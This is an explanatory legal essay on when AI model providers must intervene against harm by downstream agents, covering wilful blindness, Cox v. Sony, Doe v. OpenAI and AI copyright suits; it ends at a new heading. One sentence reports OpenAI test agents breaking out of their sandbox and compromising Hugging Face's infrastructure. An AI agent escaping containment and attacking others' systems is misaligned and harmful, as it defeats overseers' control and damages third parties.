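# Knowledge and ability to prevent harm as the trigger for an AI model provider's duty to intervene

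## The rule and what a model provider can see and do

A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that runs an AI model on its own computers and sells access to it. These companies offer chat products to the public and an API, the interface through which another company's software sends requests to the model and gets answers. An operator is a person or firm that uses the API to build or run a product on the provider's model. Many of these products are downstream agents, meaning software that uses the model to plan and take actions such as sending emails, editing files or paying bills.

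When an AI agent hurts someone, the operator is the obvious party to sue because it built and ran the agent. But the agent's plan was generated on the model provider's servers, and the provider could have declined to supply it. The knowledge-and-ability rule is one answer to when the provider must intervene. It requires the provider to act if it knows of a harm and can prevent it. US courts have used versions of this rule in disputes over copyright, trademarks and aiding and abetting, and the EU has written one into statute for companies that host other people's content. Plaintiffs now plead it against AI companies.

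The rule is hard to pin down, though it sounds like common sense when stated in one line. It has to specify what counts as knowing about a harm, what counts as being able to prevent it, and what the provider must then do.

### Knowing

General knowledge is knowing that some customers misuse the service but not which ones, and any provider with a lot of customers has it. Specific knowledge is knowledge of a particular account, act or item that is causing or about to cause harm. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a party as knowing because a reasonable party would have known it, and lawyers usually signal it with the phrase "knew or should have known".

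Actual and constructive knowledge are harder to tell apart than they look. Suppose a provider's automated filter flags an account for fraud on Monday and no employee opens the flag until Friday. A plaintiff would say the company knew by Tuesday, since its own system had picked out the account. The company would reply that its filter constantly flags harmless accounts and acts as dangerous, so a flag is only a reason to look. If the company won that point, the two sides would argue about constructive knowledge, specifically whether a reasonable company reads its flags within a day.

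A party is wilfully blind when it suspects the truth and arranges not to find out. The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, copied everything but the cosmetic features of an SEB fryer it had bought, which carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its version, but didn't tell him about the copying. He failed to find SEB's patent and cleared the product.

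The lower court had held Pentalpha liable for deliberately disregarding a known risk. Eight justices found that standard too loose. They held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk but didn't is negligent. Pentalpha still lost, because it had withheld information from its own lawyer, which met the stricter test.

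This standard is fairly lenient when applied to model providers. A provider that never builds a monitoring system is at worst careless, unless someone can show that it left the system out to avoid confirming something it already suspected. A provider whose staff suspect one account of fraud and switch off logging for that account is probably wilfully blind. A lot depends on how specific the "fact" has to be. In *Global-Tech* it was a patent on one fryer. If it were enough to believe it highly probable that some customer somewhere is committing fraud, every large provider would surely meet the first half of the test.

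The case also concerns a single clause of the patent statute, so how far it applies beyond that clause is debatable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never applied this criminal-law doctrine to a civil patent case before, and the definition could also be applied in federal criminal cases that depend on what the defendant knew.

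### Being able

A provider might have the technical means to stop a use of its model but no contractual right to do so, or the reverse. Even with both, stopping the use on its own service might not prevent the harm.

A provider is sometimes able to prevent one use of a model only by preventing every other use as well. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

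Providers write their own contracts, so they can easily give themselves the right to intervene. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of six AI services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT). All six made users liable for both inputs and outputs, and none accepted provider liability for either. All but Gemini's expressly banned jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards). A provider with terms like these will rarely lack grounds to cut off an abusive customer. But the terms can't settle the provider's duty to a third party, such as someone whose savings an agent drained, because that person never agreed to them.

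The provider's ability to end the harm by cutting off access is the least certain of the three. An operator that loses access to one model can often switch to a rival's, or to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor use, identify problem prompts, modify the model's behaviour and suspend access, while a developer that has published the weights can't monitor or correct anything afterwards. Perez writes that, with agents, the model's developer, the firm deploying it and the company supplying the infrastructure can each halt part of the system, but none can halt all of it.

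Perez also tried to measure how often anything stops a harmful AI system, and had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained, nothing stopped the system. That figure is probably too high for AI in general, since a system that somebody stops in time is less likely to end up in an incident database. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agentic systems. If that holds up, "could have prevented" will be the harder of the rule's two conditions for downstream agents.

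Different companies can also hold the knowledge and the ability to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### The act

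A provider that knows about a likely harm and is able to prevent it might have to warn the likely victim, refuse to answer, suspend the account or report to the police, and each of these requires different information. The provider needs only the text of the request to refuse, but it needs the victim's name and a way to reach them to give a warning, so it can easily know enough to refuse and far too little to warn. A mistaken report can also do more harm than a mistaken refusal, because it can bring police to someone's home, while a refusal wastes a user's time.

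### The common law starts from no duty

US tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has no general knowledge-and-ability rule. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) describes the traditional position. Under section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of judge-made law, realising that another person needs your help does not by itself oblige you to give it. In William Prosser's notorious example, an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope at hand knows that a man is drowning and is able to help, but may legally sit on the dock, smoke a cigarette and watch.

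Courts apply the same rule to controlling other people. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a suit by athletes whose coach had sexually abused them, Kruger (2021) wrote for the California Supreme Court that people ordinarily have no duty to control another person's conduct or to warn those it endangers. The exception is for a defendant with a special relationship to the dangerous person or to the victim. An opinion on the Tennessee Courts website adopts the same rule from section 315 of the Restatement. According to Justia's summary, *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, the US Olympic Committee was dismissed from the case because it had no such relationship, while USA Taekwondo, the sport's governing body, was not. The Olympic Committee was one level further from the coach, which is roughly a model provider's position in relation to an operator's users.

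The special relationships on Abraham and Kendrick's list include carriers and passengers, jailers and prisoners, and, since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, therapists and the people their patients threaten. Under section 319 of the Restatement, which the court quoted in *Sports, Inc. v. Gilbert*, someone who takes charge of a person they know or should know to be dangerous must use reasonable care to control them. None of this fits a model provider very well, because a provider can close an account but can't confine anybody.

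The exception for one's own risky conduct fits a model provider better. A driver whose car stalls in the road must take care to protect oncoming traffic, even if the stall was nobody's fault. A provider whose model supplied the steps of a fraud looks more like that driver than like the swimmer on the dock. A third exception covers voluntary undertakings, so a provider that promises to deal with abuse reports may owe a duty to those who rely on the promise.

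Abraham and Kendrick think the distinction between acting and failing to act is confused. A driver who doesn't brake has also "failed to act", and no court excuses the driver for that reason. If they are right, the provider's case is an ordinary negligence case about whether it took reasonable care. Some courts already consider knowledge and ability when deciding whether a duty exists. In a 2019 New Jersey court opinion about reporting a co-worker's sexual relationship with a minor, the plaintiff had to prove that the defendant knew or had special reason to know of the relationship. The ability to avoid the injury was one factor, along with fairness, foreseeability and the relationship between the parties.

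In Ramakrishnan's view, negligence is also the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, and it can cover "careless entrustments" of dangerous models that have no defect. But outside narrow circumstances, there is no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm, which leaves a large gap because much of the harm downstream agents can do is financial. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer's negligence causes a sales agent to malfunction and defraud a consumer, who has no negligence claim under current doctrine.

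### One request, there and back

Take a bookkeeping agent that a software firm has built on a provider's model. A user tells it to pay the month's invoices. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the loop that follows, which in this example goes like this:

1. The operator's software bundles the user's instruction with its own standing instructions and a list of available tools (read a folder, send a payment). It sends the bundle through the API with a key, a secret string that identifies the operator's account.
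2. The provider's servers run the model and send back text, which may include an instruction to use a tool: read the invoices folder.
3. The operator's software runs the tool, or declines to. The provider's servers have no part in this step.
4. The software sends the result back to the model, along with whatever earlier context the model needs, because the model keeps no memory of past requests.
5. The model returns the next instruction, perhaps to pay the first invoice, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished.

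The provider therefore receives the prompts, the tool list and every tool result that the operator passes back, and it has the operator's account and billing records. For a long job, this information can show step by step what the agent is doing, though how much of it remains available later depends on data retention settings.

The provider does not receive the actions themselves. If the operator's machine returns the text "payment sent", the provider can't tell whether money moved or a developer was testing the agent on invented invoices. It does see the steps performed by tools it hosts itself, such as web search. It doesn't see calls to rival models, so an operator can split a job between two providers, and each will see only an innocent-looking half. The provider also usually doesn't know who the end user is, because the key identifies the software firm, which may have ten thousand customers.

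Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), write that each party in an AI supply chain can usually see and control only the components it manages, and that agents that pick their tools at run time make the chain even harder to follow. Agents also hand work to other companies' agents. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, notes that these hand-offs typically go unlogged, and that the firm deploying an agent may not know which other agents worked on its behalf.

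Burgess concludes from the loop that the agent's owner is responsible for the result, however bad the model's answer, because the agent's software accepted that answer and ran the tool. This argument rests on Promise Theory, a way of modelling independent actors, and no court has to accept it. It also still leaves some responsibility with the provider. The provider is the receiving party in steps 1 and 4, and Burgess grants that the model's side is responsible for accepting and responding to prompts, since it doesn't have to do either.

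### The levers

What a provider can do about a harmful agent comes down to a handful of measures:

- It can refuse an answer, through the model's training or a filter in front of it. This is fast and narrow, but the operator can rephrase the request or take it elsewhere.
- It can impose rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send in a given time. These slow down mass spam and do almost nothing about a single fraudulent payment.
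- It can suspend a key. If the operator uses separate keys for separate products, this may take out one agent and leave the rest running.
- It can terminate the account, which cuts off every end user behind it, guilty or not.
- It can contact the operator, who can see the end user and the local logs. This is often the best-informed route, and a tip-off if the operator is the wrongdoer.
- It can report to the authorities, usually with an account name and a transcript but no proof that anything happened outside the transcript.

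An abrupt stop can itself cause damage. Perez compares the problem to a chemical plant, where cutting the power may cause the release the operators fear. An agent that loses its model halfway through moving a company's records might leave both copies unusable.

### Four questions for every case

*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in California in April 2026, gives initial answers to four questions: who knew what, what they could do, what act someone demanded of them, and whether the rule rewarded looking or not looking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints much of the complaint, which consists of allegations. The plaintiff alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce clinical-looking reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. She also alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty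 Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. She says that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse identifying him in November, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but then did nothing.

Her negligent-entrustment claim states the knowledge-and-ability rule almost word for word. It alleges that OpenAI "knew or should have known", had direct notice, and "chose not to intervene". By OpenAI's account, it suspended the user on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported, although "the situation" may mean his recent release from a mental health facility. Ability is less of an issue, because OpenAI could lock the account and did. A judge then ordered it to keep the account locked until 6 May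 and to hand over the chat logs. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, so there was no operator between the company and the user.

Besides locking one account, she wants OpenAI to warn the people its records identify as targets, escalate credible reports promptly, stop reversing safety flags without documented review, and submit to outside audits. The Volokh Conspiracy's commentary is sceptical of most of the claims because the harm looks like emotional distress without physical injury, and because the First Amendment generally blocks negligence suits over the content of speech.

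The August evidence exists only because OpenAI ran a filter and had a person review what it caught. A company that did neither would have had to explain only the November letter.

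## Internet access and music piracy in Cox v. Sony

For about fifty years, US courts of appeals applied a version of the knowledge-and-ability rule to companies whose customers infringed copyrights. The Supreme Court rejected that version in March 2026, in a case about an internet access provider that kept serving households after record labels had reported them for pirating music. The decision covers only copyright, but it is a Supreme Court ruling on whether knowing about a wrong and failing to stop it is enough for liability, and AI companies were citing it within weeks.

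### Knowledge plus material contribution

The Copyright Act makes infringers liable but doesn't mention the people who help them, so judges developed two doctrines to cover helpers. Vicarious liability applies to a company that has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if the company doesn't know about it. Contributory liability covers helping or causing another person's legal wrong, and it depends on what the helper knew.

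The federal appeals court in New York wrote the standard definition of contributory liability in *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971), a suit against a company that managed concert performers. The court defined a contributory infringer as one who, "with knowledge of the infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes to" it (quoted in law professor Tyler Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026). Lawyers shortened this to "knowledge plus material contribution".

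Thirty years later the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, applied the formula to an online service. Napster's software let people copy songs directly from each other's computers. The company kept a central index of file names, so it could find infringing files and bar the users who shared them. The court held that Napster could be liable if it received reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available on its system, and failed to act to stop them spreading. Napster couldn't comply with the injunction that followed, and it shut down.

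The same court narrowed the rule in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), a suit by a publisher of nude photographs over image search results. It held that a computer system operator is liable if it has actual knowledge that specific infringing material is available through the system, "can take simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continues to provide access. This limits the knowledge-and-ability rule to cases where the knowledge is specific and the measures are simple.

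The Supreme Court had taken a different approach in its own cases. In 1984 it ruled on the Betamax, Sony's home video recorder, which buyers used to copy television programmes. The justices held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment isn't contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. One such use was recording a programme to watch it later. Some copyright owners didn't object to this, and the children's television host Fred Rogers testified that he was glad families could record his show. Sony knew that some buyers would infringe, but it didn't know which ones and had no dealings with them after the sale.

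Grokster and StreamCast, two successors to Napster, tried to defend themselves with the Betamax rule in 2005. Their file-sharing software worked without a central index, so the companies had no control over the software once someone had installed it. The Court ruled against them anyway, because the evidence showed that they wanted people to infringe. They had sought to attract Napster's former users, they had built no filters, and their advertising revenue grew with use of the software. The Court said in a footnote that the lack of filters would not have been enough to hold them liable without the other evidence.

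After *Grokster*, an online service could be liable for promoting infringement. Lower courts could also hold it liable for knowing about specific infringement and doing nothing, but it was unsettled whether this was consistent with what the Supreme Court had said.

### The safe harbour

In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which added section 512 to the copyright statute. Section 512 contains four safe harbours, which protect service providers from liability if they meet set conditions. They cover internet access and transmission, temporary caching, hosting material that users post, and search or linking tools.

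All four safe harbors require the company to adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Caches, hosts and search tools must also run a notice-and-takedown system, in which a copyright owner reports an infringing item and the company promptly removes it or disables access to it. Access providers are exempt from takedown because they transmit songs without storing them, so they have nothing to remove when a copyright owner complains.

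A host loses its protection if it knows that material is infringing, or knows of facts that make the infringement apparent, and doesn't act quickly. It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Courts read these conditions narrowly, because every large host can delete files and knows that some users infringe, so a broad reading would leave large hosts with almost no protection. According to Ochoa, courts required knowledge of specific infringing activity, because the statute says that a host doesn't have to monitor its service, and they required "something more" than the ability to delete a file to find control.

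The DMCA makes knowledge and ability conditions for keeping an immunity. It doesn't require anyone to act, and a company that fails the conditions can still argue that it never infringed. Ochoa writes that the DMCA and contributory infringement law converged in practice, and that the "simple measures" test came to closely resemble the DMCA's rule for hosts.

### The thirteen-notice ladder

Cox Communications supplies internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Each account has an IP address, a number that identifies the connection, and everyone in a house, coffee shop or college dormitory may share one. Sony Music and other labels hired a firm called MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal uploads and downloads of songs and traces them to an IP address. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), MarkMonitor sent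 Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years, which is more than 200 a day from one complainant.

Cox described a graduated response to notices about a subscriber's account. It did nothing after the first notice and sent a warning after the second. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded to the warning. If notices continued, it suspended service until the subscriber called and was warned directly. At thirteen notices, the subscriber became "subject to termination".

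Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement during the period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The labels also produced statements in which Cox employees complained about the infringement notices and preferred to keep the revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. Both accounts could be true, since warnings might have been enough for most households, while Cox was reluctant to lose the paying customers who ignored them. But the 98% is Cox's own figure, and a household that stops attracting notices may have stopped sharing music or learned to hide it.

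The labels won on both doctrines. The jury found the infringement wilful and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or just under $100,000 each. Cox couldn't use the safe harbour because the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and its neighbours, had held in an earlier case that Cox had not reasonably implemented a termination policy in those years.

On appeal, the Fourth Circuit reversed the vicarious liability verdict because Cox didn't profit directly from the infringement. Cox charged a flat monthly fee and would have earned the same if every subscriber had stopped infringing. The court upheld the contributory liability verdict, citing evidence that Cox knew of specific repeat infringement, traced it to particular accounts, and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue, even though it believed the infringement would continue. These facts would very strongly favor a plaintiff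 under the knowledge-and-ability rule.

### The ruling

The Supreme Court reversed on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them. He held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. To prove that intent, a copyright owner must show either that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, as Grokster did, or that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

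Cox had done neither. It had sent warnings and suspended accounts rather than encouraging infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses. Thomas wrote that contributory liability can't rest only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it". That phrase is close to a definition of the knowledge-and-ability rule.

Thomas argued mainly that expanding liability should be left to Congress. When Congress wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, it usually says so, as it did in the Patent Act, but the Copyright Act is silent. The Court had recognised some forms of such liability despite that silence, and Thomas was "loath" to go beyond them. He also cited earlier statements that knowledge alone isn't enough for liability, beginning with a 1911 case about an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur*.

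Ochoa finds the opinion thinly reasoned. Earlier cases had established that inducement or a tailored service was enough for liability, and the opinion adds that nothing else is. Thomas rejected the result of the "knowledge plus material contribution" test, which the courts of appeals had used since *Gershwin*, but didn't discuss the test itself. Ochoa's stronger objection is that Thomas applied a rule about products to a service. A company that sells a video recorder can't take it back when it hears that the buyer is a pirate, but Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could decide every month whether to keep supplying them.

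Ochoa still thinks the outcome was right, because losing internet access is too harsh a penalty for alleged copyright infringement. Thomas didn't rely on the harshness of the penalty, so his rule protects a provider even when the remedy would be easy and narrowly targeted.

### Sotomayor's concurrence

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected most of the majority's reasoning. She objected first that it contradicted *Grokster*, where the Court wrote that its Betamax ruling did not rule out other common-law rules that make people liable for their own fault. Aiding and abetting is one of those rules, and the majority ruled it out without explaining why.

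She also argued that the ruling weakens a company's reasons to act against piracy. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an access provider would not be liable for selling a connection to a company it knows runs a website made up entirely of pirated material, or to a customer who explains that a more scrupulous provider has just cut them off after years of piracy. Cox was now free to drop its warning system, and its lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbour would have no effect from then on.

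Sotomayor's concurrence concluded that the majority had made the 1998 safe harbour obsolete. Congress had offered access providers protection from liability for the infringements they miss, provided they take reasonable steps against repeat infringers. That protection matters only if providers could otherwise be liable. Under the majority's rule, a provider could still be liable for promoting piracy or building a service for it, but such a provider won't have a reasonably implemented policy against infringement and so can't use the safe harbour.

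Thomas replied that the DMCA creates defences, and a defence can't create the liability it defends against. He is right, but his reply doesn't explain why Congress would write a defence to a claim nobody could win. Sotomayor's conclusion is strongest for access providers. Hosts can still face vicarious liability, and direct liability for copies on their own servers. Neither requires knowledge, so Ochoa expects hosts to keep their takedown systems running.

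Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but because the labels hadn't shown that it intended to help infringers. The Court had recently said in *Twitter v. Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* that aiding and abetting requires a defendant to assist a wrong in order to make it succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it can be liable for the shooting, even without wanting anyone hurt.

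In her view, Cox's knowledge fell short of that because each notice identified only the connection used. The infringer in a family home could be any member of the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to hospitals, universities and smaller regional internet providers, which passed them on to thousands of people whom Cox couldn't identify or control. At most, the labels had proved that Cox was indifferent, which isn't enough to show intent.

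The point about the regional providers is convincing, but the one about the family home is less so. Sotomayor accepts that after three notices Cox would be substantially certain that somebody would use the family's connection to infringe again. It isn't obvious why Cox would also need to know which family member it was.

### Trademark law kept the older test

The Supreme Court's standard for trademarks, which Thomas didn't mention, is almost identical to the one the Court rejected for copyright in *Cox*. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a case about generic drugs that pharmacists passed off as a brand, the Court held that a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa points out that "reason to know" sounds like negligence, so it is easier to prove liability under *Inwood* than under the test the Fourth Circuit had applied to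 Cox.

*Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) set the limits of that test for online services. Tiffany showed that eBay knew counterfeit Tiffany goods were common on its site. The appeals court in New York held that this general knowledge wasn't enough, and that liability required eBay to know which particular listings were infringing or would infringe in future. eBay won because it took down the listings that Tiffany reported. The judges added that a service may not be wilfully blind to particular listings.

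Trademark and copyright law can now lead to opposite results for the same customer. Suppose an operator's agent writes online listings for fake watches and illustrates them with stolen photographs, and both the watchmaker and the photographer send the model provider proof. If the provider keeps serving the operator, the watchmaker has a serious claim under *Inwood*, assuming that courts treat a model the way they treated eBay's marketplace. The photographer's claim is very weak under *Cox*, at least on a contributory theory.

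Ochoa predicts that trademark defendants will use *Cox* to attack *Inwood* and that the courts of appeals will split. A judge who wanted to keep *Inwood* could say that trademark law rests on a different constitutional power than copyright law and exists to prevent consumer confusion. But Ochoa sees no good reason for general principles of liability for helpers to differ between the two.

### The AI suits after Cox

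Before *Cox*, contributory claims against AI companies were getting past the first stage. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let news organisations proceed with claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users who got ChatGPT to reproduce articles. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), he relied on "widely publicized" instances of infringement, which is closer to general than to specific knowledge. That December, in *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) also refused to dismiss a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis.

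After the ruling, OpenAI asked for judgment against those claims, and the plaintiffs agreed to give them up. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes the resulting orders. Stein dismissed the "material contribution" claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring them again. He also refused to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory theories against Microsoft because they hadn't shown good cause for a late amendment. Ziff Davis's claims about some newer models, including GPT-5, ended without prejudice and could be brought again. The plaintiffs evidently thought they couldn't win after *Cox*, but because they conceded, Stein never had to decide how the ruling applies to a company that writes the answers itself.

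NVIDIA was less successful. The chipmaker also trains language models and distributes NeMo Megatron, a toolkit for building them. Three authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts that automatically downloaded and prepared The Pile, a training dataset that contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA (2026) argued in a brief that its toolkit was a general-purpose platform and that *Cox* had rejected liability for "knowledge and inaction alone". The plaintiffs replied in *Nazemian Supplemental brief re Cox Communications* (2026) that NVIDIA had gone beyond inaction by supplying bespoke scripts.

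Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains why Judge Jon Tigar let the authors' contributory claim proceed in May 2026 on both of the theories that *Cox* allows. For the tailored-service theory, he considered only the scripts, not the rest of the toolkit, and the authors had alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement. For inducement, writing and distributing the code was enough, and the authors didn't have to show any advertising. If other judges also consider individual tools separately, a model provider can't rely on the general usefulness of its model, because a plaintiff will look for one feature, template or tool that is useful only for infringement.

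Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from getting or using The Pile. He contrasted NVIDIA with a defendant that keeps centralised control and can block users. The plaintiffs also hadn't shown that access to The Pile attracted customers.

Within a week of *Cox*, another judge allowed a copyright case against Twitter to proceed. The photographer Michael Grecco had sent Twitter takedown notices for 111 photographs and alleged that the company ignored them. On 31 March 2026, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong applied the old "simple measures" test to his claims and addressed *Cox* in a footnote. She wrote that Twitter had been on notice, had taken no action, and was alleged to have infringed wilfully. In *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, the law professor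 Eric Goldman (2026) finds this unpersuasive, since Cox had also received many notices and a jury had found its infringement wilful. He suspects that Frimpong had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) is more sympathetic to the footnote and stresses that Cox tried to discourage piracy, while Twitter allegedly did nothing. The factual contrast is fair, but Thomas mentioned Cox's warnings to show that Cox hadn't encouraged anyone, and ignoring a notice isn't encouragement either. Frimpong herself held that Twitter's failure to remove the photographs didn't amount to inducement, which on a literal reading of *Cox* should have ended the contributory claim.

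She also held that ignoring a notice can make the host a direct infringer, because leaving the photographs up was Twitter's own decision. As Goldman notes, that argument avoids *Cox* completely. It would make knowledge and ability to prevent harm grounds for liability again, this time for direct infringement. He doubts it will survive an appeal. Another federal judge in California rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June.

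The cases against Meta are mostly about its own conduct. In June 2026, *Order Denying Metas motion to dismiss* (Lee, 2026) let film companies proceed with direct, vicarious and contributory claims. The companies allege that Meta used file-sharing software to collect their films for training its AI models, so Meta looks more like one of Cox's subscribers than like Cox.

The case to watch for model providers is the Hollywood studios' suit against Midjourney, which runs an image and video generator on its own servers. In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing that nothing shows it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied in August that their complaints contain many allegations of intent and that the motion doesn't cover their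 vicarious claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). At the end of September, the two sides were still arranging for Midjourney to hand over its training data, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that *Cox* will make suits against AI companies over users' infringement harder to win. It suggests that Congress could change the liability rules by amending the Copyright Act to define "materially contributing", specify how much knowledge liability requires, or make parts of the DMCA mandatory.

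### An access provider and a model provider

Thomas's description of an access provider doesn't fit a model provider. He wrote that companies like Cox know little about how customers use their services, can't tell one user of a connection from another, and can't directly control the use. Cox learned of an infringement only when an outside firm reported it, after the copying, and its only real sanction was to disconnect the household. A model provider receives the request before anything has happened, generates the answer on its own computers, and can refuse that one answer without closing the account. The best practical argument for Cox, that a whole family shouldn't lose the internet because a teenager shared some songs, is much weaker when the provider can decline a single request.

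A model provider's position is more like Cox's when an operator sits between the provider and the user. A software firm that buys API access and resells it inside a product resembles the regional internet providers in Sotomayor's opinion, and the model provider usually can't tell which of the firm's customers is behind a request. Unlike Cox, the model provider does see the content of the request. But the text may not reveal whether the copying is lawful, since an agent that asks for help downloading 5,000 photographs could be working for the photographer or for someone pirating the photographs.

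These differences don't matter under the majority's test, which doesn't consider control. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and a provider that bans infringement in its terms isn't encouraging it. Read literally, *Cox* would protect a provider whose staff read a transcript of an agent copying a pirate library and then let the agent continue. Sotomayor's approach might not, because the provider would know about a specific act of infringement and be almost certain that another would follow. Cox won under both approaches, but a model provider with good monitoring could lose under Sotomayor's.

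Control matters a good deal in vicarious liability, which the Court's decision did not change. A company that runs its model on its own servers has the kind of centralised control that Tigar found missing in NVIDIA's case. Pricing could also count against it. Cox charged a flat fee, while model providers usually charge API customers by the amount of text processed, so they earn a little more from every infringing request. A plaintiff would probably still have to show that the chance to infringe attracted customers, which is hard to prove for a general-purpose model.

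A plaintiff can also argue that the provider itself infringes, rather than that it helps its users infringe. In *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), the studios accuse Midjourney of "blaming its subscribers for Midjourney's own conduct" and plead contributory and vicarious liability only as a fallback. Their main theory is that the company that generates the picture is the one that copies it. Direct infringement doesn't require knowledge, so if they are right, a provider would be liable whether or not it knew about the infringement. The safe harbours might not protect it either, since they cover carrying, caching, hosting and linking to material, and a model provider generates it.

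Most harms a downstream agent can do to a stranger, such as draining a bank account, don't involve copyright. Thomas limited liability mainly because Congress hadn't written broader liability into a federal statute. State negligence law doesn't depend on Congress, so a judge in a case like *Doe v. OpenAI* may adopt the view that knowledge alone isn't enough for liability, but doesn't have to.

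## Card networks and payment processors

Plaintiffs have sued payment companies under several versions of the knowledge-and-ability rule. These companies are closer to a model provider's position than Cox was because they serve businesses more than households, their contracts let them drop a business that breaks the law, and they earn a fee on every sale, lawful or not.

### The payment chain

Suppose someone buys a handbag from a website with a Visa card. The website's payment processor passes the card details to the acquiring bank, which holds the merchant's card account. The acquiring bank sends a request through Visa, the card network, to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card. The issuing bank approves the payment within seconds, and the banks settle later. If the bag never arrives or turns out to be fake, the buyer can dispute the payment, and the issuing bank can reverse it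 through a chargeback, which recovers the money from the merchant's side. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank usually bears the loss.

The card network normally has no contract with the merchant. In 2022, a reporter asked Mastercard what it had charged Pornhub's owner for payment services. According to The Logic's *Why MindGeek was tough to quit for Visa and Mastercard*, a Mastercard executive answered that the company had no contract with the owner's advertising arm and that the acquiring bank would have charged any fees. But a network's rules bind the banks. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Visa International Service Association* (2007) describes these rules as requiring banks to investigate merchants suspected of certain illegal activities and to cut off those they find engaged in them.

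An operator has roughly the merchant's place in this chain. A model provider that sells API access directly is like an acquiring bank, and one that sells through a cloud company or a reseller is more like the card network. Either way, the provider can cut off the operator and doesn't itself commit the operator's fraud. But a model provider has nothing like the acquiring bank's exposure to chargebacks. It keeps its fee for the text even if an agent pays a false invoice.

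### Perfect 10 v. Visa

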